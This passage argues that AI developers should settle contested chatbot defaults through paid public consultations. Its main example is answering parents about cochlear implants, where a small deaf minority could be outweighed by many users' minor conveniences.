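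A default for how an AI system discusses abortion or party politics needs a proper consultation, even if the software could predict the majority's view. The people who lose have to live with the result, and a prediction that they would be outvoted is a poor reason to give them. Giving each person a veto would not produce a shared default, although users could still adjust their own settings.

If 1,000 randomly invited people each spent eight hours on the question, the total would be 8,000 hours, about a seventeenth of the time needed to ask everyone about tone. Eight hours is a lot to ask of each participant, so the company should pay them well and run such events rarely. Before the event, the company should publish the conditions under which it could reject the outcome. The company can still use inference to find the points people disagree about, so that participants don't spend time on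 rules nearly everyone accepts, but it should not count simulated answers as votes.

Inferences about people's values are harder to correct when a rule mainly affects a small minority. Suppose a developer is deciding how a chatbot should answer parents who ask about cochlear implants for a deaf baby. Some deaf people regard deafness as a medical condition, and others see it as part of a culture with its own language. If deaf people make up half a percent of users, a random sample of 1,000 users will include about five deaf people, too few to correct an inference about the group.

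Better information would not necessarily protect them, because the rule also depends on how the developer adds up gains and losses. Suppose a short answer that treats deafness only as a defect benefits 995 of 1,000 users by 1 each, because it is quicker to read, and harms the other five, who are deaf, by 100 each. The total benefit of 995 exceeds the total harm of 500, so the calculation favours the short answer even if the developer knows exactly how everyone feels. The developer has to decide separately whether small conveniences for many people can justify serious harm to a few.

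The company could reasonably start from what deaf people and their organisations have already published, draft a rule, and pay 60 deaf users to spend 15 minutes each reviewing it. This would take 15 hours in total and give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, enough to detect strong opposition if the 60 are reasonably typical. The company should commit beforehand to redrafting the rule if most of the reviewers object. It should also report the views of people who grew up signing separately from those of people who lost their hearing later, because an average could hide a disagreement between the two groups. If they disagree, the chatbot could explain both views to the parents.
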